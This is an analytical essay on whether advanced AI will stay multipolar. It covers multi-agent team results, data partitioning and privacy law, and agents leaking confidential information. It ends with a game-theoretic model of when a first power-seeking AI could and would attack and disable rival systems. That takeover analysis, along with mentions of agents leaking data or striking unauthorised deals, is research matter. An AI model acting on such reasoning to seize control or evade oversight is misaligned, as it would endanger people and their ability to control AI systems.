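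There might be no clear moment when such an intelligence arrives. A laboratory can test a single model before release, but a network may gain skills gradually, or suddenly when somebody installs a better orchestrator, perhaps with nobody measuring the whole network. One sign would be that the network routinely solves problems that none of its members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. Another would be stable clusters of agents that exchange a great deal of work. The paper therefore calls for safeguards for the network as well as for each agent.

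The hypothesis depends on individual agents having large gaps in their skills, and some of those gaps have narrowed since the paper appeared. The paper cited evidence that most models could not manage software tasks longer than about three hours. The leading models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A single agent with the right tools can also search, read filings and run code, so dividing up the financial report would make sense only if a team did it better or more cheaply.

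### Why different systems might search better

Even a model with every necessary skill might search badly for solutions on its own. The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that deep intellectual breakthroughs should come from diverse groups of AI agents. They rely on formal results about group problem solving, most of them developed with human researchers in mind.

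In a well-known theorem published in 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page showed that, under certain conditions, a diverse group of solvers outperforms a group of the best individual solvers. Suppose the possible solutions are arranged in a circle, each with a score, and a solver looks a fixed number of places ahead and moves if the score there is higher. A solver who looks two places ahead will eventually get stuck, and a partner who also looks two places ahead will be stuck there too. A partner who looks five places ahead may find a better solution, and the first solver may then be able to improve on it.

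Other models concern how a group shares its findings. Kevin Zollman, and separately David Lazer and Allan Friedman, showed that tightly connected groups can settle too early on a mediocre answer because everyone follows the first promising result. Singer and Garzino Demo illustrate this with peptic ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and research on them nearly stopped. A few dissenters continued to pursue the idea, and evidence published in 1984 supported it. Singer and Garzino Demo also use Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon's work on the division of cognitive labour, in which a community explores more possibilities because its members follow different strategies. Some members can then be cautious while others take risks, whereas one researcher would find it hard to do both.

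How far this applies to AI depends on how well AI systems meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires that no solver can find the best answer from every starting point, and that some solver can find an improvement wherever the others get stuck. A model that can solve the problem alone violates the first condition. Near-identical copies may violate the second because they get stuck in the same places. Diversity should therefore help most on problems beyond the best single model.

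It is less clear whether the diversity has to come from different base models. Singer and Garzino Demo warn that a model criticising its own work has the same gaps in both roles, but they accept that copies of one model can gain many of the benefits if each is given different instructions, such as to reason like an economist or a political theorist. An exploratory test in *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) combined two small models from different developers. The correlation between their errors fell by 0.175, but the accuracy of their combined vote rose by only 0.3 percentage points. Less similar errors therefore do not guarantee better answers, though stronger models might gain more.

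### Single agents and teams at equal cost

Five agents that debate for three rounds make about fifteen calls to a model. If they beat a single call, the cause may be the discussion or the extra computing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies to separate these effects. In 123 comparisons a team had beaten a single answer, and 53 of those wins disappeared when the single model could also produce several answers and combine them, for instance by majority vote. Across 474 comparisons with such stronger baselines, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. The gap was 1.2 points in the comparisons that controlled a specific resource, such as tokens. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these averages do not show how often teams help in general.

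There is a theoretical reason to expect a loss. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that a team's members write from it. The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, then gives

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message cannot contain more information about the answer than the material it came from. An ideal reader of C will therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of M, although real models do not use long or confusing material ideally.

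Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking*, compared a single agent with teams of agents on questions that require several linked facts. With 1,000 tokens for reasoning, the single agent answered 41.8% correctly on average, and five team designs scored between 33.3% and 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the best team design came within 0.3 points of the single agent. Teams did better than the single agent with only 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning. One team design also did better when the researchers replaced 70% of the source text with random tokens, perhaps because working in separate steps helped filter them out.

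The type of task can matter much more than these averages suggest. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four team designs on six kinds of work. Each team as a whole had the same maximum number of steps as a single agent. The table shows the percentage by which each team design's average score was above or below the single agent's.

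| Task | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software issues | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Teams of agents did better at financial analysis because they could examine news and company filings in parallel. In Minecraft, by contrast, each step depends on the one before. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and finished. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, which left fewer steps for crafting. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower the score on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, since their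 statistical model explained 37% of the variation in results. The software and command-line tests used just 20 tasks per configuration, so small differences there mean little.

Newer models seem to gain less from dividing up work. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) asked OpenAI models to build whole programs, either alone or with helpers running on the same model. On randomly chosen tasks, the helpers raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points but multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. On hard tasks, the gain from helpers fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

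The older model's main weakness was that it stopped checking its work too early. One added sentence, telling it to study the program it had to reproduce before writing code, recovered 6.7 of the 8.8 points without any helpers. Teams kept an advantage in some much longer runs. Lyu and colleagues made agents continue for many hours on three hard programs, and the team finished clearly ahead at equal cost on one, slightly ahead on another and behind on the third. Long-running single agents often kept making small edits to the same code. Restarting them with an empty conversation gave faster early progress, so part of a team's advantage comes from having agents that start fresh.

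The case for specialisation is stronger on cost. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) found that teams built better programs than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. They then combined a strong lead agent with cheaper planners, which explored how the target program behaved before the lead wrote any code. This mixed team achieved 47.5% of an all-strong team's improvement for 13.9% of the additional cost. When the cheaper models wrote the code instead, the team did worse than the lead alone. These results support Tomašev and colleagues' economic argument, but only for jobs in which a weak agent gathers information and a strong one decides how to use it.

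### When many attempts win

The strongest result for teams given the same compute as lone agents comes from tasks where a computer can score every attempt. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 agents working separately with ten teams of ten, keeping the best result from each arrangement. Each agent ran a small Qwen model for twelve hours. The teams won on 10 of 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. Much of that gain came from a formal mathematics task, on which the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best lone agent scored 19.0. The average gain on the other eleven tasks was about 12%.

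A simple formula explains the trade-off. If scores follow a normal distribution, a budget of B agents in teams of size k gives

expected best score = μ + σ × a(B/k)

Here μ is a team's average score, σ is the standard deviation of team scores, and a(n) is the expected highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It equals 0 for one draw, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. On one machine-learning task, lone agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of a hundred should score 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8, or about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. The higher average more than made up for the smaller number of attempts. A single team of 100 gets only one draw, and ten teams of ten outscored it by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers compared them.

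This fits the models of Zollman and of Lazer and Friedman, in which separate groups avoid settling on the same early idea. It offers less support for specialisation, because all the agents ran on the same model and had no assigned roles, only a shared forum for posting and reading notes. When Wang and colleagues appointed a manager to divide up the work, the teams did worse. The method also needs a reliable automatic score, which many important tasks, such as deciding a company's strategy, lack.

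### Skill, ownership and goals

A network of specialists combines different skills but may still have a single owner and a single goal. Samway and colleagues combined a strong lead, GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheap planners, GPT-5.6 Luna, and both models came from OpenAI. One company could likewise run every service that Drexler described. Different companies can also own systems that aren't specialised, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do with general models that do much the same work.

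Owners of weaker models may be able to compete to some extent by running them in teams. Wang and colleagues could run several teams of the small Qwen model for the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents working alone, and the teams did better on four of eight tasks. But the owner of a stronger model can also form teams, and the comparison did not include teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents.

Specialisation alone does not give agents different goals. A planner and a programmer working on the same request have different skills but the same aim. Singer and Garzino Demo want developers to give agents partly conflicting objectives so that they keep disagreeing. That would improve the search for ideas, but a developer who sets the objectives can also change them. Tomašev and colleagues note that a network built from copies of one base model would have less internal conflict. Such a network would be easier to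 coordinate, but its members might be less useful as checks on one another.

A multipolar outcome would require the specialists to have separate owners who could keep working if the others cut them off. A specialist company that rents its base model does not meet this condition, however good its instructions and tools are. One that runs its own model is safer, but the owner of a better general model may still learn to do the same job. This is harder if the job requires data that the general model's owner cannot get.

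## How separated data and privacy rules keep systems apart

A hospital's patient records, a law firm's case files and a person's private messages would all be useful to an AI system, but their holders have reasons not to share them. Data partitioning means keeping such data in separate stores, so that a system serving one party cannot read or learn from another party's data. If it lasts, partitioning could keep AI systems apart even when they all run on one base model. The argument has three steps:

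1. A deployed AI system is useful in proportion to the private context it can use, such as records, messages and past decisions.
2. That context belongs to many parties, who do not want to pool it or may not do so by law.
3. The systems that act on it will therefore stay separate, both in what they know and in whom they serve.

The columnist Richard Fernandez made an early version of this argument in PJ Media's *Trust the Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicting many competing and cooperating AIs, each dominant within its own "data domain". His reasons were physical rather than legal. Signals take time to travel, bandwidth is limited, and a planet-wide AI would need enormous amounts of power. A central system would have to leave quick decisions to local ones, as the British Admiralty left them to distant captains in the age of sail. The comparison supports only part of his conclusion.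 Distance is a reason to run AI in many places, but the local systems could still all serve the same principal, as the captains all served the same navy.

More recent versions of the argument depend on who holds the data. In an essay written with the venture capital firm Union Square Ventures, Weinberg and Hawes argue that the leading models have already absorbed the world's public knowledge, and that further gains will require adapting to each user. They say this takes the one dataset AI companies lack, the user's memory. Such data is hard to sell even when its owner is willing. Singh, Lu and colleagues explain in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI* that a patient will not hand over data before being paid, because the buyer could copy it, but a medical company will not pay until it can judge what the data is worth.

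### Separation in training

Developers' contracts with businesses already keep most customer data out of training. OpenAI promises in *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* that by default it does not train on inputs or outputs from its business products, which include ChatGPT for Healthcare. Anthropic makes a similar promise for its commercial products, except where a customer joins a partner programme, opts in or sends feedback. A business can still fine-tune a model on its own data. According to a summary of OpenAI's terms by ConductAtlas, OpenAI reserves the resulting model for that customer. Consumers have less protection. Anthropic asks users of its consumer products whether it may train on their conversations, and keeps the data of those who agree for up to five years.

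Federated learning lets several parties train a model together without moving their records. A coordinator sends each party a copy of the model, each party trains its copy on its own data, and the coordinator averages the results, giving more weight to parties with more data. If hospital A trains on 30,000 records and hospital B on 10,000, the new model is

w = 0.75 w_A + 0.25 w_B

where w_A and w_B are the parameters that the hospitals send back. The coordinator then distributes the new model and the cycle repeats. The records never leave the hospitals, but what the model learned from them ends up in one place. Federated learning can therefore protect patients' privacy and still produce a single central model. The privacy protection is also imperfect, since attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from a model, as Singh and colleagues note.

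In a 2025 trial by Swift, the international payments network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*.

### Separation in use

For each request, the provider's software gives the base model instructions, documents and stored memory from a single account. The model's parameters stay the same, so it retains nothing from one customer's conversation when it answers the next customer. One model can therefore serve two rivals without passing information between them, as long as the software never mixes their accounts.

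Keeping data from the provider is harder, because the provider usually runs the model on its own computers. Some contracts limit what the provider may keep. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes zero data retention, under which the company keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. But its computers still handle the text during processing. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the processor, which the machine's owner cannot read. A customer with a model's weights can also run the model on its own hardware and send the developer nothing.

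Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to work on data without decrypting it, but Singh and colleagues consider it too slow for uses such as real-time diagnosis. They also consider secure computation on data from many owners impractical for now, because each owner encrypts with a different key. Privacy technology is therefore better at keeping datasets apart than at letting their owners use them together.

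### Privacy law and professional norms

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organisations collect personal data only for specified purposes and forbids later uses incompatible with those purposes. A hospital that tested patients' blood to treat them cannot simply sell the results to an AI developer. The GDPR also distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles it on the controller's instructions. Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, a commercial customer is the controller of the personal data it sends and Anthropic is the processor.

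The EU's Digital Markets Act bars companies that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers" from combining personal data from their different services without the user's consent. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for failing to offer users a proper choice of a service that used less of their data. The first six gatekeepers, designated in 2023, included Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

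Data localisation laws require certain data to stay in the country where an organisation collected it. China, for example, requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information within its borders and to pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. Such laws divide the storage of data more than the ownership of AI systems, since one company can run the same model in data centres in many countries.

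Law can also bring data together. The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025, will require hospitals to make health data available for approved purposes, including training AI. The main rules on reuse are due to apply from March 2029. Researchers will have to work in secure computing environments and may take out only anonymous results. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed confirming in the GDPR that developers may rely on their "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data.

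Doctors and lawyers had duties of secrecy long before these laws. In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave a general account of such duties, called contextual integrity. Under this account, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting in which someone first shared the information. Whether it does depends on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind it is, and on what terms it passes. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may share with a doctor but which should not reach a bank's loan officer. A list of forbidden facts cannot capture this rule, because the same fact may be appropriate in one message and a breach in another. A personal assistant that handles both the doctor's letter and the loan application has to judge what is appropriate every time it writes to someone.

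### Two hospitals and one base model

Suppose two rival hospitals, A and B, run agents on the same base model from the same provider. The agents summarise patient notes, schedule operations and negotiate prices with insurers. Each hospital has a contract like OpenAI's business contract, which lets customers control how long the provider keeps their data and which internal sources the AI can reach.

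| Information or power | Hospital A's system | Hospital B's system | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medical knowledge in the base model | Has it | Has it | Has it |
| A's patient records and price limits | Has whatever A connects | Has none | Processes what A sends, then keeps it for a limited time or not at all |
| B's patient records and price limits | Has none | Has whatever B connects | Processes what B sends, on the same terms |
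| A version of the model fine-tuned by A | Uses it | Cannot use it | Hosts it but may not offer it to others |
| Changing or withdrawing the base model | Cannot | Cannot | Can |

How much the provider can see depends on the contract. ConductAtlas reports that, by default, OpenAI deletes inputs and outputs from its programming interface after 30 days, and that only authorised staff may view them, for listed purposes. With zero data retention, the provider would have no stored conversations to view. In either case, it could still withdraw the model without having read any patient records.

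Several changes would bring the two systems closer to being one, and none requires a different base model. If both hospitals joined a federated training scheme, their agents would share clinical knowledge but still compete for patients and contracts. If both bought scheduling from a vendor whose agent kept one memory for all its clients, that agent would have data on how busy each hospital was and could steer patients between them, even though the records stayed in separate stores. The two systems would in effect be one if their agents also answered to the same principal, which could happen if the hospitals merged or the provider's instructions began to override the hospitals' own.

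### Incentives to pool data

If private context makes an AI system more useful, combining the private context of several parties should usually make it even more useful. The value of private data is therefore also a reason to remove the barriers around it.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 265 simulated workplace scenarios. Each required a decision, such as whether to discharge a patient, that could depend on facts held by different colleagues. In one design, a single agent had everyone's data. In the other two, each colleague had an agent that saw only that person's data, and the agents exchanged messages either through a coordinator or directly. All the agents had instructions to put privacy first. The table shows averages across eight models.

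| Design | Inappropriate facts passed on | Necessary facts gathered | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the data | 36.8% | 96.0% | 71.9% |
| Separate agents with a coordinator | 26.4% | 70.0% | 48.9% |
| Separate agents messaging directly | 19.0% | 56.9% | 53.4% |

Separating the data reduced inappropriate sharing but also lowered the share of correct decisions by 18 to 23 percentage points. With Claude Fable 5.1 the drop was 12 points, so better models may reduce the advantage of pooling data.

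OpenMined, which develops privacy software, accepts in *What Is “Network Sourced” AI?* that current incentives point towards a few models absorbing everything. It argues that this would be self-defeating, because researchers, journalists and companies would have little reason to produce new information if a model immediately took it. OpenMined would prefer private repositories that release limited insights on their owners' terms, such as conclusions drawn from medical scans instead of the scans themselves. This argument gives data owners as a group a good reason to keep their data separate, but a single owner who gets a good offer has much less reason to refuse, since one sale will not ruin the market for information.

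Public and synthetic data may also make private data less decisive. A developer can generate artificial patient files to teach a model how to read a medical chart, though these files can't show which drugs a real patient takes. A hospital still needs its own records to treat its patients, but those records may add little to a model's general ability. General ability probably matters more for the balance of power. For example, an AI system that could design better chips would not need either hospital's records.

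Withholding personal data has a similar weakness as a barrier. The forum post *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?* argues that pooled personal data would help an AI manipulate people, because a more detailed model of a person makes them easier to deceive. A commenter who had worked on targeted advertising replied that most people fall into recognisable groups, so a manipulator can use data about people who resemble the target. If so, people who keep their own data private gain little protection unless similar people do the same.

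### Separate data under shared control

The hospitals' agents have different data, but they share any disposition their base model acquired in training, such as a preference for newer drugs. They may therefore act alike without exchanging messages, though the rivalry between the hospitals offsets this to some extent. Separating the data also makes some kinds of collusion harder, since agents need information about each other's prices and capacity to divide up a market, but it does not prevent coordination that depends only on a shared disposition.

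Keeping each user's data separate can even strengthen a single provider. An assistant that has stored years of a person's projects, contacts and preferences is hard to leave, because a competitor's assistant would have to start without them. Millions of people could have strictly separate memories all held by the same company. Weinberg and Hawes warn of this and want people to be able to carry their memory from one assistant to another. They think this is becoming easier because language models can translate between data formats and the Model Context Protocol gives different systems a common way to share context. The GDPR gives people a right to take personal data they have provided to another service. But European regulators' guidance excludes what a company has inferred from that data, which may be the most useful part of an assistant's memory.

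Privacy rules can favour large companies too, because much of the cost of complying is fixed. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for European visitors. The websites were more likely to drop small vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Private AI services may also favour large customers. OpenAI requires businesses that want zero data retention with its new safety monitoring to set up storage they control and meet further technical requirements, which a large hospital can do more easily than a small clinic.

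On the other hand, strict rules create demand for models that do not depend on an outside provider. A hospital that cannot send records elsewhere may run an open-weight model on its own machines. The model's developer then sees none of the records and cannot switch the system off. Control stays with the hospital along with the data, but its model is some months behind the best.

### Bargaining with private information

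Agents with separate data often have to bargain without knowing each other's limits. Hospital A's purchasing agent knows the most it may pay for a scanner, the manufacturer's agent knows what the scanner costs to make, and each benefits from hiding its figure. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared language-model agents in this kind of supply-chain bargaining with a game-theoretic benchmark of fully rational parties. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of cases but took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the benchmark. After subtracting losses from delay, they captured 66.2% of the possible joint gain, compared with 96.4% in the benchmark. Since the benchmark also assumes private information, most of this loss came from how the agents bargained, not from secrecy.

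In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some negotiating agents what the other side valued. These agents described those preferences accurately in their reasoning but did not consistently get better deals. They often made concessions for too little in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final terms. A leaked preference may therefore do less damage now than economic theory predicts, but an agent that bargained better could take full advantage of it.

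An agent can also reveal its limit without stating it. Suppose A's agent offers 80, then 90, 95 and 97.5. Each increase is half the previous one, so the seller can work out that the offers are approaching 100. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, addresses this by making an agent's negotiating behaviour partly random. The method uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much visible behaviour can depend on a secret. For any two neighbouring secret limits a and b, and any set of possible behaviour patterns S,

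P(S given a) ≤ e^ε × P(S given b) + δ

When ε and δ are small, an observer who watches the agent learns little about whether its limit is a or b. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, the method reduced an adversary's accuracy in inferring secrets by 43% to 50%, while the success rate and the value of the deals stayed above 90%. The figures may differ with real counterparties.

An agent can keep every secret and still serve its principal badly. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests for agents that reveal nothing but give way on price under pressure, and for agents that concede in a document what they withheld in conversation. It also includes a harmless request that an agent should help with, so an agent can't score well by refusing everything.

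### How well agents keep confidences

Storing data separately does not help much if an agent passes on what it reads. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on everyday requests involving a person's calendar, messages, shopping and other applications. In one example, a user asks the agent to send a colleague a list of office supplies, and the agent includes personal items from the same shopping list. Twelve of the 15 agents leaked inappropriate information in more than half of the 117 scenarios. Agents that did the tasks well did not necessarily leak less. Claude Opus 4.7 included the required information in 81.2% of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 96.6%, but among the scenarios they attempted, Claude leaked in 14.0% and Gemini in 98.3%.

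Newer models still often leak private information. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and harness, the software around the model, on 936 office tasks. In one task, a recruiter asked for an update on a job candidate, and an agent running on GPT-6 Astra sent the hiring manager details from a confidential background check. On a single attempt, the share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in another harness, OpenClaw, so the harness also affects how often a model leaks. When Opus 5 in Claude Code attempted each task five times, it leaked at least once in 46.0% of tasks.

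Agents were more careful with information that looks obviously sensitive. On average, they leaked 17.1% of the credit-card details and 29.4% of the US Social Security numbers they should have protected, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They therefore fall short of contextual integrity, which also protects ordinary facts when they would reach the wrong person. Everyday leakage is probably lower than either set of figures suggests, because both teams selected scenarios that had already caused other agents to leak. The tests are better evidence of differences between agents than of everyday leakage rates.

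Agents leak more private information in longer conversations. Sharma and colleagues had pairs of agents discuss tasks such as negotiating with a landlord, and leakage rose up to threefold when conversations went from one turn to six. Agents that shared more of the information a task needed also shared more that they should have withheld. The study used fairly small open-weight models, so stronger models may behave differently.

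Its leakage rates, from 0.8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 4.7% for Qwen3 4B Instruct, look low beside the others because they measure the share of unsuitable facts revealed rather than the share of conversations with any leak. Even if each of 50 private facts had an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%.

Agents can also leak data through shared memory. When Gupta and colleagues gave separate GPT-5.6 Sol agents a common store in addition to their private ones, the agents leaked less in their messages to one another. But the share of facts exposed to the wrong users rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. The agents could read some of the information in the common store instead of asking for it.

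Goel and Gurevych reduced leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points with three simple safeguards, and the agents also did better at their tasks. Filtering an agent's output can block necessary facts as well as inappropriate ones. In tests by Gupta and colleagues on a single agent with all the data, the filter that blocked the fewest necessary facts cut inappropriate sharing from 24.8% to about 6%, but the share of necessary facts that got through fell from 97.0% to 77.9%. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a safeguard that gives the agent only placeholders for names, dates of birth and similar details. Separate software then fills in the real values that the recipient is authorised to see. The agent cannot leak values it never received, but this works only for data it does not need to reason about.

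### Privacy and oversight

The partitions that protect customers can also hide misuse. Someone planning a cyberattack can split the work into requests that each look harmless, and a provider that keeps no records may never see them together. In June 2026 Anthropic ended zero data retention for business customers of its most capable models, requiring them to let it keep prompts and responses for at least 30 days.

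In August, OpenAI offered an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The next day, The Stack reported, Anthropic's Sholto Douglas said the company had been working with more than 100 customers on a system that would keep their data on infrastructure the customers controlled, where Anthropic's automated tools would monitor it. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic then dropped its retention requirement after businesses objected, less than three months after introducing it. Until the new system is ready, eligible businesses can use the Fable models without Anthropic retaining any data.

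Customers had more bargaining power in this dispute because a rival was offering better terms. They would have had less if one provider had been far ahead, so competition between developers helps to maintain data partitioning, just as partitioning helps to maintain competition. The protection is also only contractual, and OpenAI reserves the right in its terms to make particular models ineligible for zero data retention. Both companies' new systems also put the developer's monitoring tools inside many customers' otherwise separate deployments. The developer learns little about any one customer, but if such a tool could also block requests, it would give the developer another form of control over all of them.

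Separate data makes it harder to investigate what happens between organisations. Suppose A's agent and an insurer's agent agree on a price that neither principal authorised. Each organisation can inspect only its own agent's logs, so an investigator may be unable to reconstruct the exchange. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that a harmful pattern across many organisations can look normal inside each one, and that no single participant can test the combined system. It recommends verifiable identities for agents, logs that reveal tampering, and a cryptographic signature on each organisation's records. A signature commits the organisation to its account of what happened, but does not prove that the recorded actions took place. Cryptography can also let an agent prove a relevant fact, such as that its principal has enough money to pay, without revealing the principal's bank balance.

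## Whether the first powerful system could disable the others

Contracts, privacy rules and specialised skills keep AI systems separate only as long as no system can destroy the rest. An AI that could disable every rival would not need their data or their consent. The first very capable system would have to strike before the next one had protected itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein centre *The Polarity Problem* on a model of this race, which they call the Lag-Attack-Defence model. Their paper is still a draft. The Center for AI Safety's profile page *Simon Goldstein* lists it without a journal, though it gives one for another paper by the same two philosophers.

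### Attack time, defence time and lag time

The model concerns AI systems that plan strategically, seek power and can improve themselves. Such a system's "takeoff" begins when it comes into existence. It ends once the system is pursuing its goals autonomously and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. The model has four quantities, all of them lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (TT) is how long takeoff lasts.
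- Lag time (LT) is the delay between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

Intelligence, computing power and access to the internet matter only because they make these times longer or shorter. The simplest version of the model rests on eight assumptions:

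1. The leader can attack or pursue other goals, and the follower can defend or pursue other goals.
2. The leader attacks and the follower defends as soon as they can.
3. Both know which of them came first.
4. There are only two systems.
5. An attack always succeeds against a system without a completed defence and always fails against one with a defence.
6. There is only one round.
7. Each system decides without knowing what the other has chosen.
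8. The systems cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also give both systems the same takeoff, attack and defence times. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader can attack at TT + AT at the earliest. The follower starts LT later, so it can complete a defence at LT + TT + DT at the earliest. The leader therefore prevails if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Subtracting TT from both sides leaves

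AT < LT + DT

If both systems have the same takeoff time, it cancels out, because a longer takeoff delays the attack and the defence equally. A fast takeoff then matters in this model only if it changes one of the other three times. This is surprising, since much of the debate about a single dominant AI, including Hanson and Yudkowsky's, has been about takeoff speed. If the follower's developer spends ten extra days making its system safe, those ten days are added to the right-hand side, which helps the leader.

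A follower that defends as quickly as the leader attacks will still lose, because it starts later. If an attack takes ten days and the follower is seven days behind, it has less than three days to complete its defence.

### From durations to probabilities

Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show two ways to turn guesses about them into a probability. One is to rank the durations. Their example assumes that the lag is months, that attack and defence each take days, and that defence takes about half as long as attack.

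| Order, longest first | Probability in the example | Does the leader prevail? |
|---|---|---|
| LT, AT, DT | 0.70 | Yes |
| LT, DT, AT | 0.20 | Yes |
| DT, AT, LT | 0.01 | Yes |
| DT, LT, AT | 0.01 | Yes |
| AT, LT, DT | 0.04 | Only if AT is below LT + DT |
| AT, DT, LT | 0.04 | Only if AT is below LT + DT |

If either the lag or the defence time alone exceeds the attack time, so does their sum, and the leader prevails. This happens in the top four rows, whose probabilities add up to 0.92. The leader may also prevail in the other two rows, so 0.92 is a lower bound. For example, with an attack time of 10, a lag of 8 and a defence time of 5, the attack time is the longest of the three but is still less than the lag and defence time combined, which is 13.

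The other way is to give each duration a normal distribution and calculate the chance that the margin, LT + DT − AT, is above zero. With means of 60 for the lag, 6 for the attack and 3 for the defence, the average margin is 57 and the leader is almost certain to prevail. With means of 15, 30 and 3 and standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1, the average margin is −12, its standard deviation is √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4, and the leader's chance is about 0.003. Both sets of figures are illustrations, and their results differ almost entirely because of the assumed lag and attack time. The measured lag between today's developers could be a week or four months, depending on the method.

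Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect both the defence time and the lag to exceed the attack time. They base the first expectation on cybersecurity research, which suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. The lag depends partly on the number of projects, because more projects leave smaller gaps between them, and partly on whether capability grows smoothly or in jumps.

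Scarce resources could also protect the follower. Suppose the attack time (AT) is 100, the defence time (DT) is 50 and the lag (LT) is 51. The leader narrowly prevails, because AT is less than DT + LT, which is 101. If a shortage of resources makes attack and defence each take 50% longer but leaves the lag unchanged, AT rises to 150 and DT + LT rises only to 126, so the follower survives.

A week's lag between the leader and the follower is harmless while attacks take months, but can be decisive once they take days. If an attack takes 100 days, defence takes 20 and the lag is 7, the follower is safe because it needs only 27 days to defend itself. If better AI makes both attack and defence twenty times as fast but the lag stays the same, the attack takes 5 days and the follower needs 8, so the leader prevails.

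### When a leader would choose to attack

A leader that could win might still decide not to attack. Let p be its own estimate of the chance of victory, V the value it places on victory, F the value of a failed attack and N the value of not attacking. A leader that maximises expected utility attacks if

pV + (1 − p)F > N

which is the same as p > (N − F)/(V − F). Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect V to be far above N, because victory removes any rival that could interfere or later overtake the leader. They expect F to be somewhat below N, because a failed attack wastes resources and may bring sanctions or retaliation. The values below are invented, but they show how much these differences matter.

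| Situation | V | N | F | Leader attacks if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little to gain from peace, little to fear from failure | 100 | 20 | 10 | 0.11 |
| Failure brings heavy retaliation | 100 | 20 | −200 | 0.73 |
| Trade makes peace valuable | 100 | 80 | 10 | 0.78 |
| Heavy retaliation and valuable trade | 100 | 80 | −200 | 0.93 |

A leader that estimated its chance of victory at 0.92 would attack in the first three situations and narrowly refrain in the last. If a failed attack would leave the leader no worse off than not attacking, so that F equals N, any chance of victory is enough. Designers could also raise the threshold by building systems that care less about the distant future, because those systems would place less value on having sole control of it.

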